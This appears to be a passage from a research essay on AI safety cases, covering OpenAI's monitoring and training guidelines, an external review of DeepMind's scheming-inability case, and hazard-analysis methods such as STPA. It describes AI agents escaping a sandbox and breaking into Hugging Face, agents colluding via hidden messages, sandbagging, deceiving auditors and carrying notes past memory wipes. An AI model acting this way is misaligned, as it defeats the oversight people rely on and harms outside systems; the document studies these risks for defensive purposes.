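OpenAI could no longer rely on its models being unable to carry out cyberattacks as an argument for safety. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must instead have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development once a model reaches "Critical". According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the possibility that OpenAI's Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

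Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That may be acceptable in a well-sealed environment, but a safety case would need an argument that nothing irreversible can happen in that hour, which the monitor's detection rate would not provide.

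In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is challenging to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and attributes this to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". It thereby concedes much of what the engineers say about rigour. It is also harder to accuse OpenAI of passing off its present documents as safety cases of the established kind.

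The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use of a model. They ask for evidence in three areas:

- **Alignment:** Developers use AI agents and manual checks to find training tasks that reward cheating. They track whether the model recognises tests, and set limits beyond which this blocks the run. They also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning.
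- **Containment:** Developers strengthen the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model runs, and the systems around it. They use versions of the model from partway through training to attack both, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a person on call. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

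OpenAI also provides for doubts about a safety case, more fully than the cyber template does. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, may veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if anyone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case.

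A dissent report is useful only if staff feel free to write a damaging one. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and another, Tomek Korbak, had co-written the cyber template. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for clear rules on working with outside experts. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the three for breaking its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

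By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it considers training frontier models without live internet access responsible. As a model gains wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI expects other layers of protection to help if one fails, but a model that learned to disguise its reasoning could weaken both the monitoring and the alignment tests.

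### What became of inability arguments

Developers still use inability arguments, but for narrower claims. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox or reach the internet, which helps it judge whether the containment holds. This is an AI control argument, and Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies to it too, because a failed escape shows only what those models did with those tools on that occasion.

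Other decisions now depend on how a model behaves. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards, to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will check that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it. None of these claims is that the models are incapable of subversion.

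OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar approach for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model. A capability test would then determine when a developer must make a safety argument, but wouldn't be enough to show that the model is safe. The test would still have to be accurate. OpenAI's preferred measure is how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures it has published for that measure.

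### How the documents compare

The table compares six documents against the main parts of a safety case. The two from OpenAI describe how the company intends to make and use safety cases but do not present one for a particular model, so their rows record what OpenAI asks for or says it does.

| Document | Hazards | Context | Argument | Residual risk | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues, cyber template (2024) | Example attack scenarios | Left to the developer | Yes, from test scores to cyber risk | No estimate | Recommended |
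| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report (2025) | Nine pathways | Mainly use inside Anthropic or a major government | Yes, for each pathway | Very low but not negligible, with no probability | Yes, by METR |
| Anthropic, system card (2026) | Tests for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour | Testing before release | Up to a capability threshold | For sabotage, left to the separate report | Some outside testing |
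| Anthropic, sabotage report (2026) | Eight pathways | Use at Anthropic, other AI developers and governments | Yes, four claims and then each pathway | Very low but not negligible, with no probability | Yes, with some access to redacted text |
| OpenAI, training guidelines (September 2026) | Misaligned actions during training | Reinforcement learning only | Required before a run starts or continues | Assessed by the team and in a dissent report | Access for auditors |
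| OpenAI, risk management post (November 2026) | Escape from containment and misaligned behaviour | Research, internal use and public use | Layers of protection, in outline | Judged at each stage | Four outside assessors, under separate agreements |

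## What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind called one of its documents a safety case. Mary Phuong and colleagues published it in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, a team that included safety engineers, published their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in April 2026. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mostly from public documents. They used the methods of safety engineering and looked for what a reviewer in an older industry would expect to find.

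### DeepMind's argument and its tests

As Barrett and colleagues set it out, the argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use facts about the setting it runs in. If both steps of the argument are true, the conclusion follows, and it still follows if DeepMind is wrong about only one of the two abilities.

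According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind arrived at the first step by considering three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus.

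The second step relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can close more of them by breaking the company's rules, but it has to keep an overseer from noticing. In the awareness tests, the model typically has to notice that a setting is blocking its task and change it, for example by switching off a swear-word filter so it can write an angry email.

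Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 attempts on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best result was 42%, on a test in which it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. It did poorly on three of the stealth tests, but it succeeded about 44% of the time at sabotaging a decision and about 35% of the time at exploiting a pattern in its oversight, roughly as often as people do. DeepMind's claim about stealth therefore depends mostly on the three tests where the model did poorly.

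Even 50 failures in a row leave some room for doubt. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate that is compatible with them at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.06

A model that succeeds at a task 6% of the time is unreliable, but a company that runs it thousands of times a day could not call it incapable of the task.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety assurance, machine learning, AI testing and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project began, and could comment on a draft near the end.

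The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. It builds on Claims, Arguments, Evidence and is stricter about what counts as finished. A safety case must justify each step from smaller claims to a larger one and explain why each item of evidence supports its claim. The search for defeaters must continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. If a doubt remains, somebody has to assess and accept the risk it carries.

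Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, drew up its own model of the system, and worked out how the system could cause harm. Finally, the reviewers graded the evidence and wrote the strongest arguments they could against the conclusion.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was *not* safe, to counter the developer's wish to show that it was. They also wanted to show that external review with Assurance 2.0, which one of them had helped to invent, is worthwhile. These are reasons to check their findings before accepting them. Most of the findings are easy to check because they concern what DeepMind's paper does or does not contain.

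The formal parts of the method added less than one might expect. Many of the concerns were already clear after the first reading, at least to the more experienced reviewers. The reviewers who weighed the evidence with confirmation theory, a formal account of how far evidence supports a claim, found that the exercise helped their own thinking but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

### What the document left out

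DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". In another paper from 2025, DeepMind described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Khlaaf and Myers West would welcome that deference, but the reviewers still needed to know which events the safety case covers. A developer can specify those events and still let society decide how much risk to tolerate. Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

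The paper also doesn't describe the whole system. An AI model inside a company usually works with instructions, memory, tools, access permissions, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers drew a diagram of such a system with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model at its core. That conclusion is a little harsh, because DeepMind did give Gemini scaffolding for planning and reflection, and ran some tests in an environment with tools. But DeepMind can't learn from a test environment what the model could do with the memory and permissions it would have in daily use.

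DeepMind limited its argument to "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so a mistake there could reach billions of people.

The reviewers also found no published hazard log, risk target or estimate of residual risk. They accepted DeepMind's three threats as a useful start, but called the analysis narrative and informal. In their own analysis, they found routes to harm that DeepMind's argument doesn't cover, including some that need neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests a model in an environment mistakenly set up with a privileged account and an open internet connection. The model finds passwords, sends them outside and gains a foothold beyond the company's control.

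Barrett and colleagues rated this scenario moderately plausible. About three months later, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A safety case for internal use should therefore address the hazard of a badly isolated test environment, although the incident does not show that such a failure would cause severe harm as the reviewers define it.

### What the tests supported

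The reviewers graded the evidence by how much more likely DeepMind's results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave no probabilities because the inputs would have been too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Moderate |
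| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The evidence is weaker for the broad claims because a model can fail for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, while a model that has it still fails 60% of the time because it handles the tools badly. Someone who began with even odds would, after seeing a failure, put the chance that the model lacks awareness at:

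0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests required much the same thing, noticing that a configuration file had to change, so they counted only about three distinct tests. Repeating a test would add little if the same clumsiness caused every failure. The reviewers thought only two of the stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to get forbidden content past an automated monitor.

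Later results complicate the reviewers' count. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports that the model almost always passed three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other tests were uneven, so it stayed below the level at which DeepMind raises an alert. The three tests concern settings such as the frequency of oversight and are probably among the nine. If all nine measured a single ability, a model that did so well on three should have done well on the rest. The tests may therefore be more varied than the reviewers thought, or they may depend heavily on skills other than awareness.

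The same results also support the reviewers' objection about when the argument would expire. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that there was no measurable way to tell when it had expired, even though DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumed were missing. An assistant that understands its own setting is more useful. Less than a year after the paper appeared, a Gemini model did much better on part of the test suite.

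DeepMind had listed many of the weaknesses itself. It warned that the model might sandbag, that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that its thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. The reviewers object that DeepMind left these defeaters unresolved, without estimating the risk they posed or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

Some of the other criticisms matter less. The reviewers fault DeepMind's case for requiring Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, because guidance on the notation discourages "or" arguments. But the logic is sound if a model needs both to do harm. Their better objection is that a model may not need both. A model with no awareness of its own could still do harm if its instructions told it everything it needed to know.

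### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's claim that a model would need top human-level stealth rests on the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees. The reviewers then looked for counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither incident required anyone at the company to hide anything. Barrett and colleagues conclude that access to a powerful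 system and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered.

Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so their argument depends on CrowdStrike. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something *cannot* happen, and CrowdStrike is one under the reviewers' definition. Under DeepMind's looser definition, people could disagree about whether a day of crashed computers significantly harmed humanity.

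Both incidents were accidents that oversight failed to stop, and they are direct evidence against the premise even though DeepMind was comparing an AI model with an employee who commits sabotage. DeepMind worded its main claim to cover any misaligned model, whether or not it was scheming. The reviewers understood this breadth to be deliberate, because oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm in either case.

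Accidents can also show whether controls would stop sabotage. If CrowdStrike's controls missed an accidental fault in its update, they would presumably have missed the same fault if somebody had added it on purpose. The saboteur would only have needed to make it look like an ordinary error, which takes far less than top human-level stealth.

Accidents come to light because one change out of a great many happened to be harmful and got through. A saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, must work out in advance which change will cause damage. That takes detailed knowledge of the system, which is closer to situational awareness than to stealth. The CrowdStrike example therefore weakens DeepMind's claim about stealth much more than its claim about situational awareness.

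It also depends on one update being able to reach millions of computers at once. A company can release updates in stages and require several people to approve them, and DeepMind might reasonably argue that a model working under such controls would need great skill to cause severe harm. So the premise is false as a general statement about people under ordinary oversight, but DeepMind could defend a narrower version for a particular deployment. It would have to describe that deployment, which the paper doesn't do.

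### The three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion, but they did not try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm. The counter-cases resemble the "risk cases" that Feakins and colleagues want AI researchers to avoid, but reviewers with a background in safety engineering found them useful for identifying reasons to doubt the safety case.

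The first counter-case is that DeepMind relies too heavily on tests of behaviour. DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This is a particular problem for the tests of situational awareness, because a model would need some situational awareness to sandbag.

The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion, and that nobody knows how to demonstrate this by testing a black box. By the arithmetic used earlier for the reactor, it would take about three billion test runs without a failure. But that target applies to a system with no other safeguard, and the reactor's shutdown system could meet a much looser one because it was rarely needed. DeepMind could likewise set a looser target for its tests if some independent control would stop a misaligned model.

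The second counter-case is against human oversight, the control that DeepMind has in mind. DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. An AI model works faster than an employee and can produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of it may share the same fault. In DeepMind's own test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. If the model helps to write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

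This is probably the most damaging of the three, because the whole argument depends on oversight. DeepMind's claim is about what the model cannot do, but how much stealth a model needs depends on the people and software watching it, so the same test scores would be less reassuring under weaker oversight.

The third counter-case is that test results are never sufficient without evidence about the company. DeepMind would need to show that it controls changes between the version it tested and the version in use, that nobody (including the model) has tampered with the tests, and that managers can resist commercial pressure. These are reasonable demands of a company deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system, but a lot to ask of a research paper on testing methods.

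### Whether the safety case ever supported a release

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind meant the safety case to support a deployment decision or to serve as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a document that supports a deployment decision.

The dates suggest that DeepMind's safety case was research rather than part of the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched the model in late March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised to publish. Phuong and colleagues' paper came out in May. DeepMind may have had the results earlier, and the model card it published in June cites the safety case, so the work was not entirely separate from the release. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 described its capability levels for misalignment as "intended for illustration only" and set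 no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

DeepMind used the argument again in November, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. DeepMind called the tests an additional way to assess misalignment risk, but again set no explicit risk acceptance criteria, so it had not said what result would make the risk unacceptable.

Several of the reviewers' criticisms are much weaker if the safety case was only research. A paper that introduces new tests doesn't need a hazard log covering all of Google. The objections to the stealth premise and to the inference from test scores would still apply, because they concern whether the argument is sound. DeepMind also called its work a "safety case", which invites the stricter standard, and wrote that the models it tested were "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through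 scheming.

Barrett and colleagues call DeepMind's argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and they praise the company for publishing its tests and admitting possible defeaters. They write that the gaps "reflect the current state of the field" and are not peculiar to DeepMind. They also worry that criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. The worry is reasonable, because a company that publishes only its test scores gives reviewers much less to criticise.

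The reviewers thank Phuong for clarifying the main claim, but they don't report any comments from DeepMind on their draft, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. It did change its policy at about the same time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated ten days before the review, requires a safety case only when a model has reached a critical capability level. A model that reaches neither a critical level nor the lower "tracked" level that the company now sets for stealth and situational awareness counts as acceptable without one. DeepMind still relies on inability for its weaker models, but this policy reserves the term "safety case" for the argument a developer makes when it can no longer rely on inability.

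DeepMind may accept the risk from a model that does reach the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead to significant harm. The reviewers noticed on their first reading that the 2025 argument had avoided the question of tendencies. Researchers have since begun to test models for such tendencies. According to a commenter's summary on the Alignment Forum post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini 3.1 produced more reasoning related to scheming than versions 3.0 and 2.5 did. The commenter asked whether the newer model was less well aligned or better at spotting an opportunity to scheme.

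## Threat models chosen by developers and systematic hazard analysis

DeepMind began its safety case with three threats, while its reviewers began with a diagram of the system and found further routes to harm. Safety engineers and AI developers differ in much the same way. Engineers follow a procedure to list the ways a system could cause harm and must then account for each one, even if only by arguing that it is too unlikely to matter. AI developers usually ask experts which few scenarios would be worst and test whether a model could cause them.

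Systematic hazard analysis and a developer's own choice of threat models both depend on expert judgement, because someone has to think of each hazard. But a hazard log shows which hazards the engineers considered and why they dismissed some of them, while a developer's selection of threat models has no record of the scenarios that no expert raised. The main question is whether a developer can base a claim of safety on a selection that nobody can check for gaps.

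### How OpenAI chooses its risks

OpenAI has published its selection rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
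- The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with tools like those of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", such as sandbagging and acting for long periods without human direction. These don't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

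A safety engineer would find OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable out of place, because a hazard can exist even if nobody can test for it. A defence contractor would keep such a hazard in the log, but OpenAI's rule keeps it off the main list. OpenAI partly makes up for this with its research list, which it uses to work on threat models and measurements for the risks it has left out.

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical, as it did its other risks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would address the risk in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and investigations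 of misuse. In May 2026, much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the return to regulators.

Maynard argues that measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost act as filters on which risks companies keep in the frameworks they write for themselves. He calls the neglected risks "orphan risks". Most of these frameworks omit manipulation, though OpenAI continued to act against it after 2025 without publishing thresholds. Measurability and severity match criteria that OpenAI states openly. The influence of competitive cost is harder to establish, because published documents can show that a company dropped a risk but seldom explain why. The paper is a preprint that Maynard rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's Fable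 5 model, but anyone can check its account of how OpenAI has treated persuasion against the company's own documents.

Regulation lengthened OpenAI's list of risks but did not change how companies draw up such lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but names none of them. Its four categories match the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists as cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that other companies' frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

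### Four ways of looking for hazards

Engineers have several methods of systematic hazard analysis, and each tends to find different hazards. They could apply these methods to, for example, a tank that workers fill with chlorine from a lorry. A sensor measures the level, a controller closes the inlet valve when the tank is full, and an alarm alerts an operator if the level keeps rising.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design section by section and combines each property, such as flow or pressure, with a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, other than. If a lorry is delivering chlorine through a hose, "more flow" might burst the hose, and "reverse flow" would send chlorine back into the lorry. "Other than" prompts the team to ask what happens if the lorry has brought a different chemical. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences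 and existing protection. The guide words make the team consider combinations it would otherwise skip, but the method requires a fairly detailed design.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways each part of a system could fail. The level sensor might stick, drift or stop working. If it sticks at "half full", the controller leaves the valve open and the tank overflows. Engineers usually rate each failure by how serious it is, how often it might happen and how easily someone would notice it. FMEA covers single failures thoroughly, but it tends to miss accidents that need two failures at once and accidents that happen when no part has failed.

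Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers name an event they want to avoid, here an overflow, and work back through its causes, joining them with AND and OR. The tank overflows if the automatic shut-off fails AND the back-up fails. The back-up fails if the alarm stays silent OR the operator doesn't respond. With made-up failure rates of 1% for the shut-off, 2% for the alarm and 10% for the operator, the chance of an overflow on each filling is:

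0.01 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0012

That is about one filling in 850, if the failures are independent. A fault tree can reveal unexpected causes, but only of an event that somebody has already named. Similarly, an AI developer's threat model starts with a catastrophe that experts have chosen and traces a path to it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four stages. Analysts first identify the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and the feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could become unsafe. Finally, they work out why that might happen. STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, if the operator of a storage tank orders a delivery based on yesterday's log, the tank may be too full to take it, even though every part works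 and everyone has followed instructions.

The STPA handbook defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For a tank of chlorine, the hazard in STPA is the tank being overfull, whereas under ISO/IEC's definition it is the chlorine itself. A count of hazards from an STPA therefore can't be compared directly with a count from another method.

FMEA is hard to apply inside an AI model because engineers don't have a catalogue of how parts of a neural network fail. STPA avoids the problem by treating the model as a single component and examining the people and software around it. Mylius recommends STPA for this level of analysis and leaves the inner workings of models to other research.

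### A release committee under STPA

In a hypothetical AI company, a committee decides whether to release a new model to the public. The loss to avoid is injury to people outside the company or damage to their systems. The hazard is a model in public use with safeguards too weak for its capabilities. In the control diagram, a test team reports to the committee, the committee sends the command "approve deployment" to the release engineers, and monitoring staff report back on how people use the model. The analysts then ask how the approval could go wrong.

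| Approval is | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The public gets a model whose safeguards an attacker can easily get around. |
| Withheld | The committee holds back an update that repairs a known weakness, and people go on using the weaker version. |
| Mistimed | The model goes live on a Friday, before staff have switched on the monitoring, and nobody sees the misuse until Monday. |
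| Withdrawn too soon | The committee takes the model offline overnight, and a hospital loses a tool it relies on. |
| Left in force too long | The approval still stands months later, after new software tools have made the model far more capable. |

Experts who list their worst scenarios would probably think of wrongly approving a release, but they are less likely to think of wrongly refusing one, because refusal feels like the safe choice.

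The last stage is to ask why each of these might happen. The committee might approve wrongly because the engineers trained the model further after the test team examined it. The test results were accurate and the committee read them correctly, but they described an earlier version. Alternatively, one of the tests may have crashed, and the committee's summary had no space for unfinished tests. Or everyone with a vote may also have had a stake in the launch date.

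Each cause suggests a requirement. The release software should reject any version that doesn't match the one tested, the summary should list unfinished tests, and someone with no interest in the launch should be able to stop it. Engineers would not have found these requirements through any capability evaluation, because none of the causes is a property of the model.

Developers can use the results directly in a safety case. Mylius sets out a pattern that divides the top claim into losses, then hazards, then commands, then the reasons a command might go wrong. The bottom level is evidence that the developer has addressed each reason. For the release committee, this evidence could include a record of the software rejecting a mismatched version. If the company later changes its release process, it can trace which claims it has to revise.

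The procedure gives analysts a set of questions, but they still have to think of the answers. Analysts who left the monitoring staff off the diagram would probably have missed the Friday release.

### Mylius's study of an untrusted agent

Simon Mylius tried STPA on a more realistic system, the setup in AISI's sketch of an AI control safety case by Korbak and colleagues. He did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supervised by Benjamin Hilton, so it came from the same circle that had promoted AI safety cases. In this setup, a company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The agent can edit files and browse the web, and the danger is that it smuggles out confidential code. A weaker but trusted model monitors its work, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, software wipes the agent's memory between tasks,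 and a team of developers can shut everything down.

Mylius listed six possible losses, from stolen code to legal trouble, and worked from a list of 18 hazards. To keep the demonstration short, he concentrated on one loss and one hazard, and then traced the causes of four unsafe commands:

- The developers notice an attempt to smuggle out code but delay the shutdown, because a project is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
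- A bug prevents the memory wipe from working, and nothing checks whether the memory has gone.
- The agent persuades the auditor that a malicious piece of work is harmless, and nobody reviews the auditor's decision.
- The agent hides notes in files that it has permission to edit, and so carries information past the memory wipe.

Only the bug is an ordinary component failure. The other causes are commercial pressure, a person who could be persuaded, and a permission that the agent used in an unexpected way. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case.

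The study shows that STPA produces sensible findings for an AI system, but it is much weaker evidence that STPA works better than what developers already do. Korbak and colleagues had not intended their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was easy, and Mylius does not compare his analysis with it item by item. No other group spent the same time on the problem without STPA. A security specialist might have quickly thought of the hidden notes without using the method. Mylius says that other systematic methods might reach similar results, and that he chose his four examples for variety rather than importance.

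He also took his hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed, so the analysis systematically examined how code might leak, but not whether leaks were the right thing to worry about. This is a limit of the demonstration more than of STPA, since a full analysis would also cover the other losses and other people's interests.

Mylius recommends that a company try STPA on a real system, compare the findings with those from its current techniques, and record the cost. The trial would be more convincing if a second team worked for the same number of hours without STPA and an outsider judged both teams' findings without knowing which team had used it.

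Some evidence for systematic hazard analysis comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a small effort for a large company. But one of the two people who wrote the Google report also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and it is easier to see what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

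Mylius also makes the stronger claim that a safety case can't give high assurance unless it is based on a systematic search for hazards. He is right that readers can't judge the coverage of a list of hazards without knowing how it was made. A systematic search makes coverage easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

### Whether to concentrate on the worst outcomes

Developers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has as many uses as its users can invent, so nobody could list all its hazards, and that work on minor hazards takes staff time away from preventing a pandemic. OpenAI makes the second point in a footnote, which says that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Older methods may also fit these models poorly. *Open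 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most risk management standards for AI date from before frontier models and assume systems with a narrow purpose.

Developers could justify how they searched for hazards even though AI systems have endless uses. Engineers can do this for a reactor without claiming to have found every hazard. Most of the variety also comes from public use. Inside the company, the number of people, models and systems that control an AI agent is manageable, and Mylius's table of them has 14 entries. A developer could analyse its own training, testing and release procedures in full, even if it could never do the same for everything customers might try.

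Concentrating on the worst outcomes is easier to defend, and Mylius largely agrees with it. If experts have already identified a hazard of particular concern, he would put the effort into preventing it rather than covering every hazard. STPA lets analysts start from a single catastrophe and examine only the commands that could lead to it. A developer who cares most about pandemics therefore has a reason to study fewer losses, but still has no reason to be less systematic in studying them.

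Severity alone is a poor way to choose, however. Imagine one scenario that would kill 10,000 people and has a chance of one in 100,000 of happening in a given year, and another that would kill ten people and has a chance of one in five. The expected number of deaths a year is:

10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1

10 × 0.2 = 2

A threshold of thousands of deaths excludes the second scenario, although that scenario would kill 20 times as many people on average as the first. A society may decide to give extra weight to a single great disaster, but whoever makes that decision should consider both scenarios. The severity of a hazard is also hard to know at the outset. A leak in a test environment may look like a minor security matter, but it is much more serious if the model inside is good at hacking.

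### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls that separated them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's. Agents that should have worked alone left messages for one another in a shared internal service. Many were stuck, and the 198 tasks (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Some agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

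The model mainly responsible for the harm was for internal research only. The harm came from a capability evaluation, and such evaluations supply most of the evidence for an inability argument.

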